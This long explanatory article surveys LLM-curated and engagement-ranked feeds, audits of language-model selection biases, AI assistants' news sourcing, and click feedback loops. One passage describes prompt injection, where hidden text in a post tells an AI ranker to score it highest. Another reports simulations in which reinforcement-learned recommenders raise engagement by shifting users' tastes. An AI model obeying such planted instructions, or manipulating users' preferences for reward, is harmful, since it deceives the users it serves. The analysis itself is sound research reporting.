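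Meta launched Your Algorithm on Facebook in October, after versions for Instagram. Users can say what they want to see more or less of, and may get follow-up questions. Meta described this as a way to "interact directly with the algorithms that rank and recommend what you see" (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). That wording suggests Meta has made the existing ranker adjustable without replacing it.

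| System | What the language model does | Does it choose the items? |
|---|---|---|
| Bonsai | Scores every post against the user's rules | Yes, though recency and popularity affect the order |
| news-tldr | Rates, groups and selects stories | Yes, from sources Meenan picked |
| Noscroll and ChatGPT Pulse | Select material and write a digest | Yes, guided partly by the user's history |
| Attie | Builds a feed from a description | At least indirectly, through the rules it writes |
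| YouTube Custom Feeds | Turns a request into a separate feed | Unclear, because YouTube may still rank the videos by predicted engagement |
| Google Discover | Probably turns a request into "more" and "less" signals | Mostly adjusts the existing feed |
| Facebook's Your Algorithm | Interprets requests for the existing recommendation system | Adjusts the existing feed |

### How much does a request change?

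Google didn't say in its announcement how much a typical request changes a feed. Meta did not disclose how Dear Algo, a similar feature on Threads, weighs a request against other signals or handles conflicting ones, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Each request lasts only three days.

An outsider could measure the effect using pairs of accounts with the same history, and ask for less celebrity news on one account in each pair. If celebrity posts on that account fell from 20 in every 100 to 18, the feature would be doing very little, while a fall to two would mean it worked. The tester would need to check again a few weeks later, in case the user's clicks had gradually outweighed the request.

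El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company points to controls that few people use and that change little. The worry is fair, because Meta and Google have commercial reasons to keep ranking feeds mainly by predicted engagement. But a platform may also limit a control out of caution, since obeying every request literally would leave some users with an empty feed.

### Fifteen people and their own feeds

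The Bonsai study better shows what happens when written instructions largely determine what a feed selects. In the summer of 2025, 15 Bluesky users tried the system for a median of 11 days, built 36 feeds in total, and gave interviews before and after. Fourteen of the 15 were academics, so the study shows what such people can do with this kind of tool but does not measure how popular it would be.

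Participants often wanted to see less of certain posts, and fifteen of the feeds included instructions to filter out or reduce content such as outrage, American news or politics. One person had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky but still saw political posts. With Bonsai, that person could read researchers' posts about their work without their posts about politics. Another participant was relieved that liking a post no longer counted as a request for more of the same.

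Seven people each judged 60 posts against the written descriptions of two feeds. They rated 70% of the posts as relevant or perfectly relevant and 16% as not relevant, and said the feed should have excluded another 7%. At that rate, a feed of 30 posts would include about two that the user had asked not to see. Some of the irrelevant posts were intentional, since GPT-4o's scoring prompt called for neutral material. The judges did not repeat the exercise for Bluesky's standard feeds, so the 70% doesn't measure how much better Bonsai was.

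Participants differed more over effort than over accuracy. One summed up the problem as "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control". Four worked hard on their feeds and thought the results were worth it. Five made few changes and were content. The other six were disappointed by their first feed and either gave up on it or built another.

Some participants found it hard to write down what they wanted. One wanted posts that matched their sense of humour but struggled to describe it. Another wanted to see less of a war or political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt wrong saying so when other people had to live through it. Skipping those posts would have sent a similar signal without the participant having to state the preference.

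Bonsai also accepted requests that it couldn't fulfil. One person asked for local users and for accounts followed by people they already followed. The system had no data on either, but built a feed anyway. Its text box let people request anything, including options that a conventional settings menu would not have offered.

### How the reading goes wrong

Even a clear request can produce a poor selection, because of how language models process text.

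A model that compares several items may choose differently when the same items come in a different order. If the software always lists the newest stories first and the model tends to favour items near the top, the feed will favour new stories even though nobody chose that. A designer can test for this by shuffling the list and running the model again, and reduce it by averaging several shuffled runs. Scoring each item alone avoids the problem, but the feed may then show ten articles about the same earthquake because the model scores each one without seeing the others.

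Models can also read only a limited amount of text at once. If X's 1,500 or so candidate posts averaged 40 words each, they would total 60,000 words, which leading models can read at once. But 1,500 news articles of 800 words each would total 1.2 million words, too many for most leading models. Even when everything fits, a model may overlook something in the middle of a long input.

Designers get around the limit by summarising items first or dividing them into batches. But a detail left out of the summary can't influence the final choice, and two reports of the same event may end up in separate batches and appear as two stories. Meenan makes such duplicates less likely by giving the model a list of existing story groups with each new batch.

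Digests can also contain invented details. Meenan guards against this by requiring an exact quotation for every important claim and using ordinary code to check that the quotation appears in the article. This is a strong check because the code looks for an exact match, whereas a second model could accept a sentence that merely sounds right.

The code's test can still pass a misleading quotation. If an article says, "The minister denied that she had taken the money," the words "she had taken the money" would pass because they appear in it exactly. A later model that saw only those words could approve a false headline. Longer quotations would make this less likely, but would also give the model more to read.

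People can deliberately manipulate a model's choices by putting instructions in posts. A language model receives both the user's request and the posts as text, and it may mistake instructions in a post for the user's. Someone could add a line to a post, perhaps in a picture or in tiny type, telling any AI that reads it to give the post the highest score. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A post that fools the model doesn't need votes, so the attacker can do without the large numbers of fake accounts that spammers used to overrun Digg.

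The harm a malicious post can do depends on the system's design. Bonsai's model can answer only "no" or "yes" with a number, so a malicious post could at most push itself to the top. Its published scoring prompt doesn't tell the model to ignore instructions inside posts. If a model ranks a list of posts together, one post could include instructions to remove the others. The risk is more serious for an agent with access to a user's accounts, because a post could contain hidden instructions to do something other than choose news.

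Publishers can also adapt to these systems openly. Five days after Google's announcement, 1492.vision was advising small sites to focus on clearly identifiable subjects and to teach readers to ask for the sites by name.

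## What biases do language models bring to the choice?

A language model can favour some posts over others even when none contain hidden instructions. Researchers test for this by showing a model a set of posts, asking it to pick the best few, and comparing its picks with the rest. The same four researchers published two such audits in 2026 and found that models strongly prefer posts about news and social issues to posts about daily life, and that this preference also affects whose posts they choose.

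### Ten posts out of a hundred

In *Polarization by Default* (2026), Pagan, Barrie and colleagues drew 5,000 posts each from X, Bluesky and Reddit. They repeatedly gave a random 100 of these to GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash and asked for the top ten. The models received only the first 200 characters of each post's text, with no information about its author, its number of likes or the person they were choosing for.

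The researchers began the instruction in one of six ways. In five, they asked for posts that were either interesting to a general audience, popular, engaging, informative or likely to start a debate. The sixth was only "Rank these posts." They ran each of the 54 combinations of three models, three platforms and six instructions 100 times, which produced 5,400 selections of ten posts. The paper's figure of 540,000 selections is higher because it counts every post that a model considered, including repeats.

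The clearest result was that the chosen posts were almost always more polarizing, on average, than the pool, as scored from 0 to 1 by a separate classifier. The gap was widest, at 0.23, when the instruction asked for debate. "Rank these posts", which named no aim, came second at 0.21, ahead of the request for engaging posts at 0.16, so leaving out the aim did not make the choice neutral. Even this instruction gave some guidance, because every version ended by asking for posts "from most to least relevant" without saying relevant to what.

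To compare different biases on one scale, Pagan and colleagues converted each gap into R², the share of the variation in a trait that goes with being chosen. For polarization it averaged 0.055, or 5.5%, which sounds negligible. Their formula is:

R² = d² ÷ (d² + 4)

In this formula, d is the gap between the average chosen post and the average post in the pool, measured in standard deviations. Solving for d gives √(4 × 0.055 ÷ 0.945) ≈ 0.48, or about half a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average chosen post would be more polarizing than about 68% of the pool. The 68% figure is only a rough guide because the actual scores cluster near both ends of the scale.

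It's less clear that the score measures polarization. The same classifier also sorted the posts by topic, and the average polarization score closely matched the share of posts about "news and social concern". The score was 0.45 on X, 0.80 on Bluesky and 0.82 on Reddit, while the share was 45%, 78% and 82%. When the models looked for debate on X, the score rose by 0.41 and the share of news posts by 42 percentage points. A model that merely preferred news, even neutral reports, to posts about daily life might therefore have seemed to favour polarization. The second audit did not use a polarization score, and found that topic was the best predictor of what a model chose.

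Toxicity, meaning how rude or hateful a post sounds, depended much more on the instruction. The pools had an average toxicity score of about 0.13. When the models were told to pick engaging posts, Claude's choices averaged 0.14 higher than the pool and Gemini's 0.12 higher, roughly double the pool's score, while GPT-4o mini's averaged only 0.03 higher. When told to pick informative posts, all three models avoided toxic ones. A feed's designer can therefore reduce toxicity a good deal by not asking for engaging posts.

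The researchers could estimate authors' politics only on X, where profiles include a short biography. The pool was 43% right-leaning and 18% left-leaning, and most of the rest was unclear. On average, the models raised the left's share by 9.0 percentage points and lowered the right's by 4.2. On these figures, right-leaning authors still supplied more of the chosen posts than left-leaning authors (about 39% to 27%), although the paper says the models inverted the platform's political composition. The left's gain also depended on the instruction. It was 17 points when the instruction was to look for debate, 14 when it was "Rank these posts" and zero when it was to look for popular posts.

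### When authors state their own politics

The political labels in the first audit were guesses that two small language models made from the biographies and posts of just 279 authors. The wording that made an author seem left-wing could also have been what led the selecting model to choose that author's posts.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, solved this problem with 10,000 posts by 1,000 X users who had reported nine characteristics, including age, race, income and ideology, in a YouGov survey. They reused the six instructions and two of the models, and replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This time they compared the ten posts the model chose with the 90 it did not.

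Given only the text of posts, the models over-represented left-leaning authors by 3.8 percentage points and right-leaning authors by 2.6, and under-represented centrists by 4.9 points and the centre-right by 2.4. They over-represented authors aged 65 and over by 3.5 points and under-represented those aged 25 to 34 by 2.7. They also under-represented Black authors by 1.6 to 2.7 points, depending on the model. Claude and Gemini favoured posts by men, while GPT-4o mini slightly favoured posts by women.

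No model had information about who wrote these posts, so the differences must have come from the text. For example, 49% of posts by over-65s were about news and social issues, compared with 15% of posts by 18- to 24-year-olds. If a pool contained equal numbers of posts from each group, a model that picked at random from the posts on those topics would choose about three by older people for every one by a younger person, even without information about anyone's age.

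Hiding the author's identity prevents a model from using it directly, but the model can still favour subjects or styles that one group uses more. Besides news, the models favoured longer, more negative and more opinionated posts. When the researchers adjusted for topic, length, tone and similar features, the typical link between an author's characteristics and being chosen shrank by about a third. Of 78 links that had been statistically significant, 25 no longer were. The other 53 could reflect unmeasured aspects of the writing, or clues to identity that the models picked up from the text.

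### Adding likes and names

The researchers then also gave the models follower counts, likes and reposts, and finally the post authors' survey answers. For each group, the table shows its share of the chosen posts minus its share of the passed-over posts, in percentage points. The figures are medians, so they differ slightly from the averages above.

| Authors | Text only | With engagement counts and identity |
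|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | +4.0 | +8.2 |
| Centrist | −5.0 | −9.1 |
| Right-leaning | +2.1 | +1.0 |
| Republican | +1.3 | −2.5 |
| Highest income bracket | +3.7 | +6.8 |
| High-school education only | −3.2 | −5.7 |
| Black | −2.1 | −2.4 |

Most gaps widened, mainly because the models could see engagement counts. Telling them who the authors were added little. Like counts carry earlier inequality into the new ranking, because accounts with large audiences collect more likes whatever they post. Even without seeing any counts, the models chose posts whose authors had a mean of 57,000 followers, compared with 6,300 for the posts they passed over. When they could see likes and reposts, the mean for chosen posts rose to about 116,000. A few huge accounts explain much of the size of these means, since the median author in the pool had only 133 followers.

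Systems such as Bonsai, which combine a model's scores with popularity, could widen the gaps in a similar way.

There were exceptions. Older authors lost part of their advantage when the models saw engagement counts, and Republicans went from a gain to a loss. The small effect of disclosing identity may not apply to other designs, because in this test the survey answers were labels attached to each post and the models already had several other pieces of information to use.

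### Why the two audits disagree about the right

Both audits found that the left gained. But the right lost in the first audit and gained in the second, at least when the models received only text. Comparing chosen posts with unchosen ones, rather than with the whole pool, explains little of this difference, because it makes each gap only about a ninth larger.

The labels probably matter more. The first audit identified almost no centrists, because the models used to infer authors' politics usually either assigned a side or gave no answer. Someone who rarely posts about politics would have been classed as unclear. The unclear group lost 5.0 points, much like the centrists in the second audit.

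The two samples of right-leaning authors may also have written about different things. If models choose mainly by content, they could favor right-leaning authors who post about immigration over those who post about golf. After the researchers in the second audit adjusted for content, the effect for right-leaning authors was no longer distinguishable from zero for any model, but all three models still favored left-leaning authors.

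There is therefore better evidence that left-leaning authors have a modest advantage than that right-leaning authors have a disadvantage. But the survey participants were older and more centrist than X's users in general, so the size of either effect on the whole platform is unknown.

### Newer and larger models

Both audits tested only models older than those the same companies now offer. The first audit used versions available in December 2025 and January 2026, and GPT-4o mini was already an old, small model by then. Newer models may choose differently, but there's no good reason to assume the biases disappear as models improve.

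*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) used 1.9 billion data points to test how models treat the names of politicians, countries and companies in otherwise controlled texts. The models favoured left-wing politicians over right-wing ones and wealthy Western countries over poorer ones. Larger models showed more bias, although training models to follow instructions reduced it. The preference for the West persisted when the prompts were in Chinese or Russian. The study did not test feeds, but a model that rates news by "impact" could apply the same preferences and rate a flood in Belgium above a similar one in Bangladesh.

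### Favourite outlets

A model that curates news can usually see where each article comes from. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the source matters to 12 models from six providers. The models first compared pairs of stories that had the same meaning but different outlets' names attached, and chose which had higher journalistic standards. Many models consistently preferred certain outlets. The larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to agree with each other.

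The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that presents articles from the left, centre and right side by side. Each model had to choose one of three articles about an event. The researchers hid the outlets' names in one version, showed them in another and swapped them in others. Most models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets. Swapping the names noticeably changed the models' choices, and they chose a right-leaning article more often when it carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name.

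Telling the models not to favour any source barely reduced their preferences and sometimes strengthened them. A more specific instruction worked better in a shopping test. Telling GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price when choosing an Amazon seller raised how often it chose the cheapest offer from 48% to 70%. The same may be true of news, because an instruction to prefer articles that quote original documents gives the model a criterion to apply, which "don't be biased" does not.

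The models' preference for some outlets changed their choices even when the article stayed the same. Such a preference can be reasonable, since some outlets check their facts more carefully, and human editors also trust some sources more than others. But it also depended on whether the model recognised the name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name, but only 53% when given the X handle @apfactcheck. If names affect the choice this much, an impostor with a convincing name could benefit from another outlet's reputation.

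Khan and colleagues could not find the cause. They checked whether the models favoured outlets whose names often appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in training data, but Fox News appeared near it often and ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared near it less often and ranked high.

### A taste for machine-written text

Some of the items that models choose from are now written by AI, and models may prefer them. In an experiment by Walter Laurito and colleagues, published in 2025, five models chose between human-written and AI-written descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film. For products, the models chose GPT-4's description 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose it 36% of the time.

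Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the results and found little sign that models recognise their own writing. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general preferences would predict, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. An effect above 4.6 points is therefore unlikely, but the data can't rule out a small one. A publisher who rewrites articles to suit one model may thus gain an advantage with several.

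Where the researchers recorded the order of the options, that order alone decided a median of 40% of the choices. One model chose the first description 92% of the time in one run, and another chose the second 89% of the time in a different run. Laurito's team showed every pair in both orders, so the bias toward one position did not create the preference for AI text.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, instead found no preference for AI text when models did not know who had written each text. They chose the AI version 49.4% of the time. That share fell to 29.8% when the AI text was labelled as AI-written, and rose to 64.1% when it was falsely labelled as human-written. A preference for AI text may therefore depend on the kind of writing, and labelling AI posts could reverse it. Neither study used news, and the product experiment used models as old as GPT-3.5.

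AI text may also have an advantage before a language model reads anything, because some of the search systems that build candidate pools rank AI-written passages above human ones with a similar meaning. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces this partly to training examples in which the passages marked as relevant differed from the others in fluency and other surface features. The systems learned to treat those features as signs of relevance, and AI text tends to have them.

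### Would a journalist have chosen the same stories?

Preferences would matter less if models generally agreed with experienced journalists about what is news. In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025) tested this on a narrow subject, the use of AI in newsrooms. Three of the researchers rated 75 story leads from 1 to 5 for newsworthiness, and five OpenAI models rated the leads they found.

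The models came within one point of the average human rating between 72% and 92% of the time, but on a five-point scale it's easy to be within one point of a middling score. The paper's other statistics show that giving every lead the average human rating would have produced smaller squared errors than any of the models did. The models also generally rated leads too highly. They were somewhat able to distinguish better leads from worse ones, since their ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.23 to 0.52.

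The journalists hardly agreed with each other either, so they had little shared judgement for a model to match. Pairs of them scored between 0.03 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In a one-week trial, OpenAI's o3 extracted 274 leads from 89 articles, and a reporter on the team checked 20 of them. The reporter gave similarly high ratings to only half of the leads that the model rated 4 or 5. The model overrated vague ideas that sounded technically new and underrated practical effects. But it found three leads that the reporter hadn't known about and considered highly newsworthy. On this evidence, a model is more useful for narrowing down material than for choosing the top story.

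### When assistants pick the sources

AI assistants also choose which sources to use when they answer questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to check how well they do this. For their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

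They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Sourcing problems included giving no source or citing one that didn't support the claim. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, while the others ranged from 30% to 37%. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%.

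When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini used a satirical radio segment as a source for part of its answer and presented the jokes as fact. The link it gave for the segment led to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information.

These percentages aren't error rates for ordinary use. The questions included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most people wouldn't add, and the journalists were judging how assistants had treated their own employers' work. The figures are also old, since the assistants produced the answers in May and June 2025. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen by then, from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

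The EBU said in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 results.

Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, which can make conspiracy theories seem more legitimate. In September 2026, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) found chatbots giving users content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). The preference for established outlets that Khan and colleagues measured evidently doesn't exclude all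 other outlets.

### From simulations to live feeds

The two Pagan audits don't show that X's For You feed favours the left. The feed's ranker doesn't read the posts, although the first audit cites reports of a handover to Grok, and studies of the live feed in 2023 and 2024 found that ranking favoured conservative posts.

A language model's biases could still enter X's feed through Grok's spam labels. If Grok mistook one side's posts for spam more often than the other's, more of that side's posts would disappear from the feed, even ones the ranker would have scored highly. Bekavac and Mayer could not inspect how Grok assigns these labels, so this is only a possibility.

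The audits are more relevant to feeds in which a language model chooses the items, such as Bonsai's or an agent's daily digest, though even there the model usually has a request or a history to work from. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, wrote a personalised version of the task for YouTube, in which a model receives summaries of up to ten videos that a user recently watched and ranks 30 others by how well they match. With those instructions, the ranking should depend less on the model's default judgement of what is relevant.

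How much personalisation helps depends on how many items match the reader's request. If a reader asks for cricket and the pool contains ten posts about it, a feed of ten has to include them all, and the model's biases hardly matter. If 200 posts are about cricket, the model still has to choose ten, and it may again favour longer, angrier posts or those from particular outlets. Personalisation may therefore remove the bias towards news over sport but leave other biases in place.

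Live feeds can also be more selective than the simulations, which would make a bias larger. The audits' models kept 10% of the posts, but a feed that chose 35 posts from X's 1,700 or so candidates would keep only 2%. If the model's scores and the polarization scores both followed bell curves, and the correlation between them stayed the same, the gap would grow from half a standard deviation to about two-thirds.

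Researchers could test this by collecting real user requests, finding all the posts that match each one, and comparing the model's choices with a random selection from those posts. Any consistent difference would come from the model. Neither Pagan audit did this, so their percentages are better evidence of which biases to look for than of how large those biases are in anyone's feed.

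## What goes wrong when a feed learns from its own user?

A feed that learns from one person picks up that person's biases in addition to those of the language model. If a reader opens every story about celebrity divorces and later regrets it, a system trained on those clicks will show more of those stories. Clicks are also poor evidence of what the reader likes best, because readers can't click on stories the feed never showed them.

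People click on things they don't value, a small early imbalance can grow until one subject fills the feed, and a system may get more engagement by changing its user's tastes than by serving them. Researchers have good evidence from real platforms that what people click on differs from what they want, but the evidence that systems change people's tastes to increase engagement comes from simulation.

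### Clicks show impulse as well as judgement

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a social media user to a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping someone takes it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

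Their mathematical model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post, there is a probability p that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets something out of the posts only for a while, and after each one there is a probability q that it is still interested. While its interest lasts, a post is worth v on average. Every post also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. The average length of a visit, in posts, and its average value to the reflective self are:

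length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

value = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the posts the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the posts the user scrolls through after wanting to stop. The table uses invented values: q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Strength of impulse (p) | Posts wanted | Extra posts | Length of visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
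| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

In the last row, a visit would last 19 posts and have a value of −4, so the reflective self, which decides whether to open the app, doesn't open it.

A platform that tried to make visits as long as possible would choose the fourth row, where the visits are worth nothing to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the platform can change only the strength of impulse. Engagement climbs steadily until the user suddenly quits.

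The platform can't detect the drop in value in time from the length of visits. Suppose it had instead found better posts, so that the reflective self stayed interested for 14 posts rather than 10. Visits would also have lasted 14 posts, as in the third row, but their value would have risen from 5 to 7 instead of falling to 1.

Posts that are hard to resist can also be more enjoyable. If v rose by 0.4 as p went from 0 to 1, the value of a visit would peak at 6 when p was 0.5. Some appeal to impulse would therefore be good for the user, but the longest visits would still have no value.

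The platform in this model is motivated by its users' happiness rather than greed, but it wrongly treats long visits as a sign that they are happy. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the same error would arise in a browser extension that re-ranked posts by the user's activity, or in an AI agent that learned only from its owner's clicks.

The exact result depends on the strong assumptions that the platform sees only the length of visits and that users can judge precisely when the app stops being worth opening. Real platforms also have surveys and "not interested" buttons, and they know how often people come back. It's also debatable whether a feed should always favor what users want on reflection. Someone who spends an hour on silly videos may be tired and need that.

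### Snap decisions can be more prejudiced

Impulse can affect whose posts people choose as well as how many they read. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, asked people to pick films that strangers had recommended. The researchers randomly assigned the strangers names suggesting that they belonged to the participant's own group or to another. Participants preferred films recommended by their own group, especially when they had to hurry. A recommender trained on the hurried choices was more biased than one trained on the unhurried ones.

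The researchers then audited two parts of Facebook. Users reported scrolling through News Feed more automatically than through People You May Know, which suggests new friends. American users also rated how much they wanted to see each of their friends' posts. Facebook tended to rank posts higher when users wanted to see them more, but it ranked posts by friends of another race below equally wanted posts by friends of the user's own race. On average, own-race friends' posts in the least wanted quarter ranked nearly as high as other-race friends' posts in the next quarter up.

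Agan and colleagues detected no such bias in the friend suggestions. They found the same pattern in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims.

The lab experiment supports their explanation better than the Facebook audit does, because News Feed and People You May Know differ in other ways besides how carefully people use them. Participants may also have said they wanted posts from other groups because it sounded good, but that should have affected their answers about friend suggestions too.

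A feed can be prejudiced even when its user isn't. Suppose half of all users click on 10% of posts, whoever wrote them. The other half click on 10% of posts by their own group but only 6% of posts by others. A model that pools everyone's data would predict a click rate of 10% for own-group posts and 8% for the rest. If the posts were otherwise alike, it would rank all own-group posts above the rest, even for users who had treated both equally.

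### How a small lead becomes a one-sided feed

A feed can become lopsided even if the reader chooses every click carefully. Suppose a reader is equally interested in politics and sport, and clicks on one in ten posts about either. On the first day, a feed of 100 posts happens to have 55 about politics and 45 about sport, so the reader clicks on slightly more politics. The system then divides the next day's feed in proportion to the square of each subject's total clicks.

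| Day | Politics posts | Sport posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 45 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 69 | 31 |
| 4 | 83 | 17 |
| 5 | 96 | 4 |
| 6 | 99.8 | 0.2 |

The reader's interests haven't changed. If the feed stayed as it was on day 6, it would show a sport post about once every six days, and the reader would click on one about every two months. Anyone looking at the records would conclude that the reader cares only about politics.

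Squaring the totals imitates ranking, which gives the leading subject more than its proportional share of the top places. If the system had divided posts in proportion to clicks, the feed would have stayed at 55 to 45. The leading subject gains a cumulative advantage, as on voting sites, but within one person's feed.

Engineers can avoid the error by dividing the clicks by the number of posts shown, which gives 10% for both subjects. X's ranker does something similar, since it predicts what a user will do with a post they see. But the calculation still requires data, and a subject that no longer appears in the feed produces none, so the feed has to keep showing some posts with a low predicted chance of a click.

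Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated such loops for 100 artificial users with fixed tastes. At each step, ten new items appeared and every user picked one item based on their own tastes and its place in the list. The researchers compared four common types of recommender with random recommendations and ideal ones based on users' true tastes.

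The similarity score for two users' choices was the number of items both had picked divided by the number at least one had picked. If two users each picked ten items and had four in common, their score would be 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25.

When the recommenders trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the effect soon faded. When the recommenders retrained at every step on data they had helped create, users' choices kept growing more alike, but users didn't value what they picked correspondingly more. Users who got the least value from their choices had generally converged most with their nearest match.

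Personalisation can make readers more alike while also putting them in separate bubbles, although the two effects seem contradictory. A recommender with only a rough picture of two similar readers will steer both towards the same items, so each sees a narrower range and they become more like each other. Chaney and colleagues found in a preliminary test that weighting the training data could reduce the sameness and increase the value users got. But their simulation left out boredom, which might make real readers look elsewhere before a feed became very narrow.

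There are signs of a loop on X, where people often reply to posts they dislike. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results from the Stanford-led team that found X's ranking amplifying posts at odds with users' values. To look for a cause, the team calculated how well each user's ranking of 19 values matched the values in the posts they engaged with, on a scale from −1 (the exact reverse) to 1 (a perfect match).

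Likes and reposts fitted people's values fairly well, but replies did not. Among Democrats, likes scored 0.25, reposts 0.41 and replies −0.07. Republicans' replies scored 0.06. In Twitter's 2023 weights, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, so a user who argued with infuriating posts might well have been shown more of them and argued again.

Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether replies cause the mismatch. They also had few replies to study. They could match 961 likes, reposts and replies to values, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which suggests about 65 replies.

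### Changing the user instead of the feed

A feed can also make its predictions come true by changing what its user likes. Some recommenders use reinforcement learning, a training method that can reward a system for long-term results, such as total engagement across many visits. If fans of one subject are easier to satisfy than others, the system can increase engagement by turning more users into fans. Nobody has to plan this, because the training strengthens whatever choices led to more engagement.

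Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated this problem in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented tastes as points on a circle and started all the artificial users near the same point. Some tastes elsewhere on the circle made users' choices more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement from users who had those tastes. Users' tastes gradually shifted towards what they expected to see.

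The table shows the engagement each recommender got. It also shows how much users would have valued the same choices with their original tastes, and with the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
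| Rewarded over time | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Rewarded over time, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender with a long-term goal got 31% more engagement than the one with a short-term goal, but its users ended up choosing things that had no value by their original tastes. The short-term recommender pushed tastes in the same direction, though less strongly, so a short-term goal only partly protects users.

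The penalty counted all three columns towards the reward. It kept users closer to their original tastes but reduced engagement by 30% compared with the unpenalised system. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but it might matter to a company that depends on advertising.

A real company couldn't look up its users' true tastes. The researchers therefore trained a model to infer tastes from records of what users saw and chose, and used it to train another penalised recommender. This one did almost as well, with a total across the three columns of 15.52 compared with 16.05. But the inferred tastes made the unpenalised recommender look better than it was, with a total of 8.91 instead of the true 6.33. A company relying on such estimates might underestimate the harm.

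Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that changing people's tastes would be rewarded, so it shows how the incentive could work but not whether any live feed has acted on it. Seven weeks of X's ranked feed moved some users' opinions to the right, but that experiment gives no reason to think X's software had learned to do this because it increased engagement.

Some changes in taste are also welcome. A reader who discovers opera through a feed may be glad of it, and a feed that never changed anyone's tastes would be dull.

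### What people say they want

If clicks are a poor guide, a platform could ask users what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a test of this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten posts from each person's ranked feed and the first ten from a chronological one, then showed that person the posts in random order and asked, for each, whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

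The differences below are in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| How much users wanted the posts | +0.06 |
| How much users wanted the political posts | −0.18 |

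Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. But compared with posts in the chronological feed, they wanted to see the ranked feed's posts only slightly more, and its political posts less.

To make a third list for each person, the researchers then sorted the roughly 20 posts by that person's answers (yes, indifferent or no) and kept the top ten. These posts were less angry and less partisan than those on Twitter's list, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping posts by the other side. The new list contained fewer attacks on the person's own side and about as many on the other side.

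In the Facebook audit, ranking by what people said they wanted had the opposite effect, reducing the advantage of people's own race or religion. The Twitter researchers suggest that favouring one's own political side is partly a considered choice. If so, giving people time to think won't remove it.

A larger pool might have produced a better list. Twitter's ranking had picked about half of the 20 posts, so the pool may have contained few civil posts from the other side. When the researchers used hostility to break ties between equally wanted posts, the list became much less hostile without showing people more posts from their own side.

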